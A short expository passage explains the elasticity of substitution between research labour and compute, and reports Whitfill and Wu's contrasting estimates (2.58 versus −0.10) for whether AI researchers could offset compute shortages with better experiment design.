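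Plentiful AI researchers would help most if their labour could replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace another and zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 between labour and compute when they counted all research compute, but −0.10, which is effectively zero, when they counted the compute needed for experiments at frontier scale. If the first estimate is right, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of compute by designing better experiments and running fewer of them, but if the second is right, most of them would have to wait for more compute.
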